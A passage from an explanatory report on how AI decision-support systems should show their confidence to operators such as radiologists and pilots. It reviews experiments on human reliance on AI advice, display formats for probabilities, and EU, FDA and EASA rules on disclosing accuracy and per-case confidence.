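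The assumption about how people behave has some support. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 judgements by 471 people on four tasks, such as dating paintings and recognising cities from photographs. On average, people moved further towards the machine's answer when its confidence was higher, even on tasks where the right answer didn't become steadily more likely as confidence rose. People did better with the machine's help than alone on all four tasks, but with that help they outperformed the machine only on the city photographs, the task with the fewest alignment violations. Four tasks that differ in many other ways are too few to show that alignment was the reason.

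"Rational" is a questionable name for this behaviour, because a doctor who knew the figures in the table would have good reason to break the rule. People can also learn to break it, as more than half of the participants did in Li and Steyvers' reversed experiment. The theorem is better understood as a warning about operators who follow a natural habit and rarely find out when it fails.

### Testing alignment with a card game

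In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea in an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones. They guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could change their guess.

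The AI was calibrated by design. To vary its alignment, the researchers biased which cards participants saw. One group saw a fair sample, another saw a sample biased away from the AI's probability, and a third saw one biased towards it. A fourth group saw the same kind of sample as the third, but with the AI's probabilities multicalibrated using data from 302 of the participants.

| Cards shown | Maximum alignment error |
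|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 |
| Biased away from the AI's probability | 0.10 |
| Biased towards the AI's probability | 0.20 |
| Biased towards it, with multicalibration | 0.12 |

Participants whose first guess was not the pile's more common colour switched to that colour more often in the two best-aligned groups than in the third group, by at least 15 percentage points. Multicalibration raised the share of best final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

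The 15-point difference is poor evidence for the theory. According to the theory, misalignment does harm by lowering the best result that someone with the natural habit can achieve. But the calculated best result was almost the same in every group, so something else must have caused most of the difference.

The way the cards were biased is a likely cause. Suppose a pile is mostly red but the bias makes a participant see mostly black. In the group whose cards were biased away from the AI, this happened only when the AI's probability of red was even higher than the true share, so the AI always pointed strongly to red. In the group whose cards were biased towards the AI, it happened only when the AI's probability of red was too low, so the AI pointed weakly to red or wrongly to black. The experiment therefore shows mainly that advice helps more when the adviser doesn't share the operator's errors,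 just as agreement between models is more useful when the models don't share errors.

The comparison with multicalibration has fewer confounds, because both groups saw the same kind of cards and only the AI's probabilities differed. Two points is therefore the better estimate of the effect of realigning a display, at least when the realignment removes less than half of the alignment error.

### Does alignment make learning easier?

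Alignment might matter more over time. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study how quickly a decision-maker can learn when to act. They measure this by regret, the total benefit lost over T cases compared with always using the best rule.

Without alignment, the learner may need a separate answer for every combination of the operator's confidence and the machine's. With |H| levels of the first and |B| of the second, there are situations in which the regret of any learner grows at least in proportion to

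$$\sqrt{|H|\cdot|B|\cdot T}$$

With perfect alignment, there is a single cut-off on the machine's confidence for each level of the operator's. The learner only has to find these cut-offs, and the regret grows at most in proportion to

$$\sqrt{|H|\cdot T\,\ln T}$$

The number of cut-offs to learn does not depend on how many levels the machine can display. With 4 levels for the operator and 13 for the machine, the learner has to find 4 cut-offs instead of 52 separate answers.

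Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this with learning algorithms on recorded data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs had less regret than one that learned each combination separately, even though none of the data were perfectly aligned. The exception was the income-prediction task, where higher machine confidence often didn't mean a higher chance of the outcome.

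A learner can find cut-offs without full alignment if, at each level of the operator's confidence, illness becomes more common as the machine's probability rises. The table of 600 patients meets this condition, since the share who are ill rises from 25% to 90% among doubtful cases and from 40% to 60% among suspicious ones. A learner could find the best rule there, which is to treat doubtful cases when the machine's probability is 70% and never treat suspicious ones, but a doctor might not accept it.

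The tests did not include human learners, and the theory assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every case, which many radiologists do not. A hospital could instead estimate the cut-offs from past cases with known outcomes and give them to its radiologists, so that they would not have to learn them case by case.

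## Display formats for one verdict, several models, numbers and words

A hospital with a calibrated fused probability still has to decide how to display it. The screen can show one verdict or every model's, as a number or a word, before or after the doctor has formed a view.

### One fused verdict or several models

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, compared advice from one, three and five AI advisers. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. For each case, participants answered, read each adviser's label and short explanation in turn, and then answered again. The advisers were decision trees from a single random forest, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. The 348 participants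 were online workers, not experts.

Before any advice, people were right 64% of the time. They were more accurate with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. For income, final accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and for dating the medians were 68% and 64%. Five advisers were not reliably better than one in any task. For 88 of the participants, the researchers gave the three advisers faces, names and a chatty tone, but this changed neither accuracy nor reliance.

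Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. The table covers the groups with three advisers and uses the switch and keep rates from the discussion of reliance. "Advice" here means the label the majority chose.

| Task | Switched to right advice, advisers unanimous | Same, advisers split | Kept a right answer against wrong advice, advisers unanimous | Same, advisers split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
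| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, people who had first answered correctly gave up their answer about four times in five. Tsuchiya and Baba call this overreliance, but it was partly sensible to follow unanimous panels more readily, because they were right more often. People gained slightly more right answers from unanimity than they lost. In the income cases where they had first disagreed with the majority, they ended up right 57% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 51% when it was split.

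With five advisers, a single dissenter reduced the majority's influence. People who disagreed with the majority about reoffending switched to its answer 67% of the time when it was unanimous and 38% when one adviser dissented. Accuracy still rose after advice in all three tasks when the advisers split four to one. When they split three to two, accuracy didn't reliably improve in any task, and people became less sure of their income and reoffending answers.

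These results don't show whether a hospital should display one fused verdict, because no group saw only the majority's label. A majority vote of three independent advisers, each 70% accurate, would be right 78.4% of the time. These trees shared their training data, so their majority was probably less accurate than that, but it may still have been more accurate than the people who read all three opinions. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which simple averaging or voting usually did better than people who weighed the opinions themselves.

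Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) note in *Uncertain About Uncertainty* that people who have to merge several experts' estimates commonly average them. A doctor who averages 90%, 80% and 60% will get about 77%, even if the three classifiers used separate evidence and the product rule's 98% is right. If the system fuses the scores before displaying them, the choice of rule at least falls to someone who can check it against past cases.

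Showing each classifier's label would be even worse. In the running example, the screen would show a unanimous "disease" and hide the split over whether to treat. This kind of display led people to abandon their own correct answers. If the screen shows individual classifiers at all, it should show their probabilities.

### Numbers, frequencies and words

Some systems replace the number with a word such as "likely", but official scales define that word differently. In *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for US intelligence agencies, "likely" means 55% to 80%. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), it means at least 66%. A 60% risk is therefore "likely" only on the ODNI scale. The scales also differ for low risks, so a 15% risk is "very unlikely" on the ODNI scale but "unlikely" on the IPCC scale.

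Readers' interpretations of probability terms vary more than the scales do. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews experiments on the IPCC's terms. People gave the same term very different numbers, the ranges for different terms overlapped heavily, and some readers put the terms in the wrong order. Readers also tended to interpret terms for high probabilities as too low and terms for low probabilities as too high. A conversion table helped only slightly. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that readers often ignore such tables, which may be one reason.

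People interpret a probability phrase better when its numerical range is printed next to it, according to two studies cited in *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*. That paper's own participants matched most of the IPCC's phrases to roughly the intended probabilities, but they complained that the phrases carried too little detail and suggested adding the numbers. The paper also reports that people read a phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is severe, so "likely tumour" may convey a higher probability than "likely cyst" on the same screen.

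Even a perfectly understood word can be too coarse for a decision. On the US intelligence scale, 60% and 77% are both "likely". The boundary between "likely" and "very likely" happens to be 80%, the treatment threshold in the running example, but a less toxic drug would have a different threshold, while the boundary would stay at 80%. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" includes probabilities both above and below the 80% threshold.

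People who prefer words sometimes argue that a precise number gives a rough judgement too much authority. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, observe that national security experts defend vague probabilities this way, and that hardly anyone has tested the claim rigorously. The argument is weaker for a classifier, since developers can count how often verdicts displayed with 77% confidence are correct.

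Vague hedging can also make people doubt right answers along with wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedged answers made people less confident and less willing to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. Explaining the uncertainty may not help much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions was the same on average whether the AI explained its uncertainty, its verdict or nothing, though their confidence did rise when the AI's certainty was high.

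Frequencies are a third option, and the best-known evidence for them comes from medicine. Suppose 1% of screened women have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 90% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. Padilla and colleagues report that 79% of gynaecologists who got such percentages gave the wrong answer to a question about a patient's risk. After training in turning percentages into counts, 87% answered correctly. In counts, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy women. So 9 of the roughly 98 women who test positive have cancer, a risk of about 9%.

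The doctors had difficulty combining three numbers, and a calibrated display has already combined them. Writing "77 in 100" instead of "77%" may therefore help much less. But a count such as "Of 130 past patients with this score, 100 were ill" gives the probability and also shows how many cases it is based on.

### A separate line for the strength of the evidence

The IPCC's "confidence" ratings reflect the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence behind a finding, and how far experts agree. US intelligence agencies also rate evidence and likelihood separately, and ODNI's rules forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

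The separation has not worked well. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* reports that IPCC authors and readers have been confused about how the scales relate through several revisions of the guidance. Specialists also merge the scales. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not", which turns a rating of the evidence into a probability.

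US intelligence agencies have had the same trouble. According to NIU (2024), a paper that the National Intelligence University wrote in 2019 and the government later released, senior officials kept asking what the combined statements meant. The ban on combining them in one sentence followed in 2015, but agencies were still issuing new guidance in late 2018. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports, and a rating that rarely varies gives readers little information.

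NIU considers it nonsensical, for example, to say that a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour but that the analysts have low confidence in this judgement. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a similar real case in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. In 2007 the director of the CIA told President Bush that a Syrian reactor was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could offer this only with low confidence because nobody had found the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. The statement made sense to him because it covered both what the analysts believed and what they could show.

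Friedman and Zeckhauser think "confidence" fails because it combines three things: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable analysts disagree, and how much the estimate might change with more investigation. They tested whether readers can use all three. Their 223 participants, mid-career officers and officials at the US National War College, read short scenarios such as a proposed raid to free hostages. In that scenario, the probability that the hostages were in the building was 60% or 75%, and the statement about each of the three things was either favourable or unfavourable, at random.

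Each of the four pieces of information changed some of the participants' judgements. The statement about further investigation had about twice as much effect on whether they wanted to gather more information first as on any other question. This is good evidence that trained readers can distinguish a probability from statements about its basis when those statements are specific. The study could not measure whether their decisions improved, because the scenarios had no right answers, and participants did not have to decide within seconds.

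In each of two experiments by Padilla and colleagues, 90 online participants decided night by night whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000, and an unprotected freezing night cost $6,000, so the best rule was to send them whenever the chance of freezing exceeded one in six. Participants saw a graph of the forecast temperatures, first alone and later with a note that the forecasters had high, medium or low confidence in the forecast.

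In the first experiment, people took slightly too much risk without the note. With it, they became more cautious as the stated confidence fell, and at "low confidence" they sent blankets more often than the rule required. Padilla and colleagues recommend adding such notes whenever possible. But they calculated the best rule from the graph alone, so the experiment can't show how cautious people should be when a forecast has low confidence. The nights without a note also always came first, so the note's effect can't be separated from the effect of practice.

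People also didn't all respond in the same direction. In the second experiment, where the spread of the forecast also varied, between 32% and 41% of participants took more risk with a low-confidence note than with none. For a classifier, the main weakness of a bare "low confidence" label is that the operator can't tell from it which way to adjust the decision. Caution means sending the blankets in the alpaca task, but with a toxic drug, one doctor may think it means withholding the drug and another may think it means treating the disease.

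A statement about what to do next avoids this problem. A doctor who reads "few patients like this in the training data" has to guess what that implies, whereas "a blood test could change this decision" suggests an action.

### Ranges, dots and colours

Weather forecasters have long had to turn the output of an ensemble into something the public can use. They run a model many times, and the spread of results shows how predictable the weather is that day. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, note that forecasters often kept this information from the public because they didn't know whether it would help people make decisions.

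Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested this with a task that Padilla and colleagues later adapted for a study involving alpacas. Participants had a budget and decided each night whether to salt the roads. Those who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. This result solidly supports showing a probability instead of a verdict alone, but it doesn't show which way of presenting the probability is best. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, adds that it was unclear whether all users benefit equally.

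Ranges are riskier because readers regularly misread 95% intervals, according to Padilla and colleagues' review. Even professors and physicians who use these intervals in their own work make this mistake. Graphs that show the whole distribution work better. One of the most successful is the quantile dotplot, which might, for example, stack 20 dots along a temperature scale, each representing a 5% chance. If three dots lie below freezing, the chance of frost is 15%. In several experiments, people made better decisions or more consistent estimates with dotplots than with intervals or smooth curves.

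A dotplot only works for a quantity, such as a temperature or the size of a tumour, and a diagnosis of "ill" or "healthy" isn't one. Developers could show 77% confidence by drawing 100 small figures and colouring 77 of them, but the dotplot experiments don't show that this would work better than writing "77%".

A display could also show the three classifiers' probabilities as a range from 60% to 90%. Doctors could easily mistake this for an interval that probably contains the true risk, when it only shows the lowest and highest of the three outputs. The range also includes the 80% threshold, so doctors could use it to support whichever choice they already favor, treating or waiting.

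Colours and categories are quick to read, but each boundary reflects a judgement, not shown to the operator, about how serious each kind of error is. If amber covers 50% to 80%, a patient at 79% looks the same as one at 51% but different from one at 81%. If a boundary matches the threshold for action, the colour becomes a recommendation, which is useful only if whoever set the threshold weighed the errors correctly for this case.

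There is little evidence on these choices from trained operators under time pressure. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* criticises a cockpit weather radar that sorted storm cells into hazardous, possibly hazardous and not hazardous, because each pilot had to decide what "possibly" meant. Showing probabilities did not solve the problem in another study, where pilots underestimated the risk of areas that the display marked for avoidance and flew into them. The simulator and combat experiments described earlier favour updating the displayed confidence continually and, for soldiers, placing it inside the target's symbol. They provide less evidence on whether a percentage, a word or a colour works best when operators have only seconds to read it.

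Lee and Byon's *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Facilitated Decision Support System for Emergency Call Takers* proposes a display that lists more or fewer possible incidents depending on how unsure the model is, much like a prediction set. They evaluated it on real police emergency reports. Testing on such reports can establish whether the list contained the right incident, but not whether a call taker would read it during a stressful call.

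### Before or after the operator's own judgement

A system can show its probability at once or hold it back until the operator has answered. Holding it back is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they can use the advice. According to the research summary in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), cognitive forcing may reduce overreliance, but it takes effort.

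Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all answered before seeing any advice, so their experiment can't show what difference the order made. It does show that people who answer first can still rely on advice poorly. Participants with a single adviser switched to its right answer in only 36% of the possible cases when predicting reoffending and 59% when predicting income. When the adviser was wrong, they gave up a right answer in 27% and 51% of cases, respectively. Committing to an answer may even make people defend it. The confident quiz teams described earlier stuck with wrong answers most often.

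The order in which the advisers' opinions appear may also matter. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants saw the opinions one at a time, and one participant remarked that "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring." Showing all the opinions together might exert less pressure, but the experiment did not include such a display.

The better argument for asking first is that it creates a record of the doctor's own estimate. Without that record, a hospital can't calculate switch and keep rates, calibrate the machine separately for confident and doubtful doctors, or find out how much the two sources overlap. A radiologist who spends two or three minutes on a patient has time to enter one number, but a pilot in a stall does not, so the system should show the pilot its output immediately.

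### A display for the running example

Suppose the three classifiers all use the same scan, so the developers average their outputs to get 77%, and a check on past cases confirms that this is about right. The figures below for past patients are invented.

| Element | What the doctor sees | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's estimate | "Enter your probability of disease", before anything else appears | Partly tested: it may reduce overreliance; its value as a record is inference |
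| Fused probability | "Probability of disease: 77%" | Tested: probabilities helped in weather tasks, but radiologists gained nothing on average |
| Track record | "Of 130 past patients at 75–79%, 100 were ill" | Inference: counts helped doctors with a different problem |
| Threshold | "Treatment threshold: 80%" | Inference from the costs of the two errors |
| Members | "Models: 90%, 80%, 60%, all from this scan" | Partly tested: visible splits between labels changed reliance; probabilities and the note on the shared scan are inference |
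| Next step | "A blood test could change this decision" | Partly tested: security officials used such statements when deciding whether to wait |

The display leaves out the label "disease", although all three classifiers chose it, because the label would encourage the doctor to treat even though the probability is below the threshold. The display also leaves out the word "likely", which would add nothing to 77%, and any rating of the system's confidence in its own probability.

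The line about the blood test follows from the numbers. A probability of 77% is odds of about 3.3 to 1, and the threshold for treatment is 4 to 1. A positive result would justify treatment even if, among patients with the same scan findings, it were only 1.2 times as common in the ill as in the healthy.

The track record covers 130 patients, so chance alone could easily move the observed share by seven percentage points in either direction, and the true risk could be above or below 80%. A doctor who notices this would be right to conclude that the choice is close and that the test would help more than studying the percentages further.

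A sonar operator with only ten seconds could not read six lines. The combat experiments suggest building the probability into the contact's symbol. The only addition that seems worth the space is a mark showing that two sensors contradict each other, though this suggestion is also an inference. Before relying on either display, developers should test it against a plain "77%" with the people who will use it, and measure the harm their decisions cause rather than ask which display they trust.

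## What regulators require systems to tell their operators

A regulator can require a company that sells a decision-support system to report average accuracy in the documentation, display a confidence with each case, or show that operators use the output correctly. A company can meet one of these duties and neglect the others. A doctor who reads in the manual that a system is 94% accurate still can't tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Showing a probability for every patient may not improve decisions either, as Agarwal and colleagues found with radiologists.

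European and US rules are strictest about average accuracy. Neither the EU's AI Act nor current US guidance on medical software requires systems to report a confidence measure for each case.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices, and stand-alone systems in fields such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It exempts purely military systems, such as a navy's sonar classifier.

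Article 13 sets out what the provider (usually the developer) must tell the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state "the level of accuracy, including its metrics", and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe the human oversight measures, including any technical ones that help deployers interpret the output.

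Other items are conditional. Providers must report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", and give information that helps deployers interpret the output only "where applicable". Article 13 doesn't mention a confidence value for each case. A provider may display one to help with interpretation, but must then describe it in the instructions. These instructions go to the hospital, and the radiologist using the system may never read them.

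The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises Article 14 of the EU AI Act as a duty to design systems that people can oversee effectively, and Article 15 as a duty to achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. A confidence score could help with both, but neither article requires one. The articles also don't require an experiment to show that overseers do both.

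None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. A hospital that buys a scan-reading system today therefore has no legal right to the Article 13 instructions, although existing EU medical device law still applies.

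### US guidance on decision support

In the United States, the duties depend on whether the software is legally a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software from that definition in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in guidance that it revised twice in January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the 6 January version, which replaced one from 2022. The current version is dated 29 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

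To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart recordings. It must work with medical information about patients, support recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for those recommendations. A classifier that analyses scans is therefore always a device, whatever it displays, but one that fuses recorded symptoms with laboratory results might be exempt.

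For exempt software, FDA recommends that the output include "knowns/unknowns for consideration", such as missing or corrupted patient data. This is the closest the guidance comes to disclosing uncertainty for each case, but it concerns gaps in the data, not the probability that a recommendation is right. FDA also recommends that the software or its labelling describe the validation results, so that a doctor can see, for example, which groups of patients have "untested or highly variable algorithm performance". These recommendations don't cover software that reads scans, where confidence scores are common.

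FDA denies the exemption to software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. It adds that automation bias, its term for the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, increases when action is urgent. In some cases, developers "may need to perform usability testing".

### US guidance on AI-enabled devices

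For software that counts as a device, the most relevant document is a draft guidance that FDA issued in January 2025. The final version is on the B-list of FDA's guidance agenda. Even final guidance is generally not binding, and "should" in it indicates a recommendation. The law, however, requires labelling that lets a qualified practitioner use the device safely for its intended purpose.

The draft describes in detail how to report average performance. It recommends measures such as sensitivity, the share of ill patients the device detects, and positive predictive value, the share of its positive results that are right, all with confidence intervals. Readers can easily mistake these intervals for the device's confidence in a single result. If sensitivity is 84%, an interval from 83% to 85% shows how precisely the study measured that average, not how likely one patient's label is to be right.

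Under FDA's draft guidance, makers of fused systems should describe any ensemble methods and output calibration to the agency's reviewers, and FDA suggests including a diagram of how the models' outputs combine. The draft treats output uncertainty mainly as information that helps reviewers interpret the outputs. Companies should explain to users what the output means and what any extra measures on the display mean, including a confidence score if there is one, but FDA doesn't ask every company to show a score. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, goes further than the draft, advising that manufacturers will need to consider displaying confidence levels and making users check any output below a threshold.

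FDA gives more attention to evidence about users than the AI Act does. For AI that helps doctors interpret medical images, FDA notes that the main evidence usually comes from reader studies, in which the intended users work with and without the device. Usability tests can also check whether users "consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret, and apply information" about the device. A reader study can show that a device helps, but showing that its confidence score helps would require comparing the same device with and without the score.

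The draft also warns that a device can appear more accurate by rejecting "low-quality" inputs that may really be the difficult cases. FDA recommends reporting how many cases the device rejects and recalculating performance as if it had got them all wrong. If a device rejects 100 of 1,000 scans and is right on 855 of the other 900, its accuracy is 95% on the scans it accepts and 85.5% if the rejected scans are counted as errors.

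### What the user of a sample device sees

To show what a public summary might contain, the FDA invented a product that screens for "Disease X" from a ten-second heart recording. The example shows how little users may see of a device's uncertainty. The user gets one of three messages, none of which includes a probability: Disease X is present and the patient needs further evaluation, Disease X is not likely but the doctor should use clinical judgement, or the recording failed the quality checks. The invented validation study has 25,000 patients, a fifth of whom have the disease.

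| Message | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Share of messages that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease X present | 4,200 | 3,400 | 55% |
| Disease X not likely | 800 | 16,600 | 95% |

The summary reports both percentages, but a doctor who sees only the screen has no reason to suspect that "present" is wrong almost half the time. Being right 55% of the time may be good enough for a screening test, because the next step is an ultrasound scan of the heart rather than a toxic drug, but the wording of the message is a problem. In a clinic where 5% of patients are ill instead of 20%, the same device's "present" would be right only about 21% of the time.

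The doctor may not learn about later problems either. In the example, software recalculates the device's performance every six months and, if the result is out of range, automatically e-mails the hospital's administrator and the manufacturer.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, based on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect this framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

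In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA describes transparency as the information that "users, organisations and authorities" need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. This definition includes the person at the controls, whereas Article 13 addresses the organisation. The amount of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, but this doesn't specify when a pilot needs a numerical confidence value. Icing seems to be a case where one would help, since pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's simulator study had fewer stalls when they saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence.

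EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and calls for a workable role that includes training, alerting, override and recovery. To use an override well, a pilot needs to be able to tell when the system is likely to be wrong.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Average performance | Confidence for each case | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Adopted, but high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Required in the instructions | Not required | No user trial required |
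| FDA, exempt decision support | Final guidance | Summary of validation results recommended | Unknowns in the patient's data, but no probability | Usability tests in some cases |
| FDA, AI-enabled devices | Draft guidance | Recommended, with confidence intervals | Not required; explain it if shown | Reader studies or usability tests, depending on the device |
| EASA | Proposal | Limitations and assumptions | Depends on the context | A workable human role, including training |

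### A system that passes on average

Suppose a fused system labels one scan from each of 10,000 patients and displays 95% confidence every time. It gives 9,900 patients a common label, which is right for 9,405 of them, exactly 95%. It labels the other 100 patients "rare tumour", but only 60 of them have it. Overall accuracy is 94.65%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound is about 94.2%, so the system meets a target of 94%.

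The error affects the patients with the rare label. The toxic drug from the running example has a treatment threshold of 80%, so a doctor who believes the display will treat all 100 patients. Treating the 40 who don't need the drug does 160 units of harm, while treating nobody would have done 60 units of harm to the 60 who do need it.

The provider can meet the accuracy item in Article 13 by reporting 94.65%. Reporting performance by patient group might not reveal the problem either. If 62 patients in the sample have the rare tumour and the system detects 60 of them, its accuracy for that group is 97%, higher than for everyone else. Such a breakdown can omit the figure that matters, which is how often a rare-tumour label is right.

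The more general wording of Article 13 gives a hospital a better argument. Nobody can interpret a displayed 95% correctly, or use it appropriately, if predictions shown with that figure are right only 60% of the time. A provider that knew of the error would also have to disclose it as a circumstance that may lead to risks to health. The word "foreseeable" arguably extends this duty to a provider that never checked, since classifiers are well known to learn rare classes from few examples. But a provider could respond by removing the percentage and keeping the label, which would leave the doctor with even less information.

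The FDA draft offers more ways to catch the error. The positive predictive value for the rare label would be 60%, with an interval from about 50% to 70%, and anyone who compared this with the displayed 95% would see the problem. In a similar example, the draft notes that users may benefit from a warning when a model suggests a rare disease presentation that appeared in only a few training patients. But it doesn't explicitly recommend making the comparison for each label. A calibration plot that pools all the labels would show 94.65% against 95%, so the system would appear very well calibrated.

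FDA doesn't expect a study to include enough patients for firm conclusions about a subgroup unless the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. But small subgroups are still worth checking, because even ten rare-tumour labels could reveal an error this large. If the system were right 95% of the time, four or more of the ten labels would be wrong in only about one in 1,000 such samples.

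User tests could easily miss the error. In a reader study of 300 scans with the usual mix of patients, about three would get the rare label, too few to affect the average result. A rule that users must check low-confidence outputs, like the one Emergo by UL describes, would also miss it, because the wrong labels all show 95% confidence.

Putting the 60% in the manual is not enough either. FDA cautions that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not control it adequately, including when the risk comes from poor performance in a subpopulation. The company should correct the displayed number or make the system abstain when it suspects the rare tumour. Regulators could close much of the gap by also requiring the company to state, for every label that can trigger an action, how often the label was right at the displayed confidence and how many cases that figure is based on.
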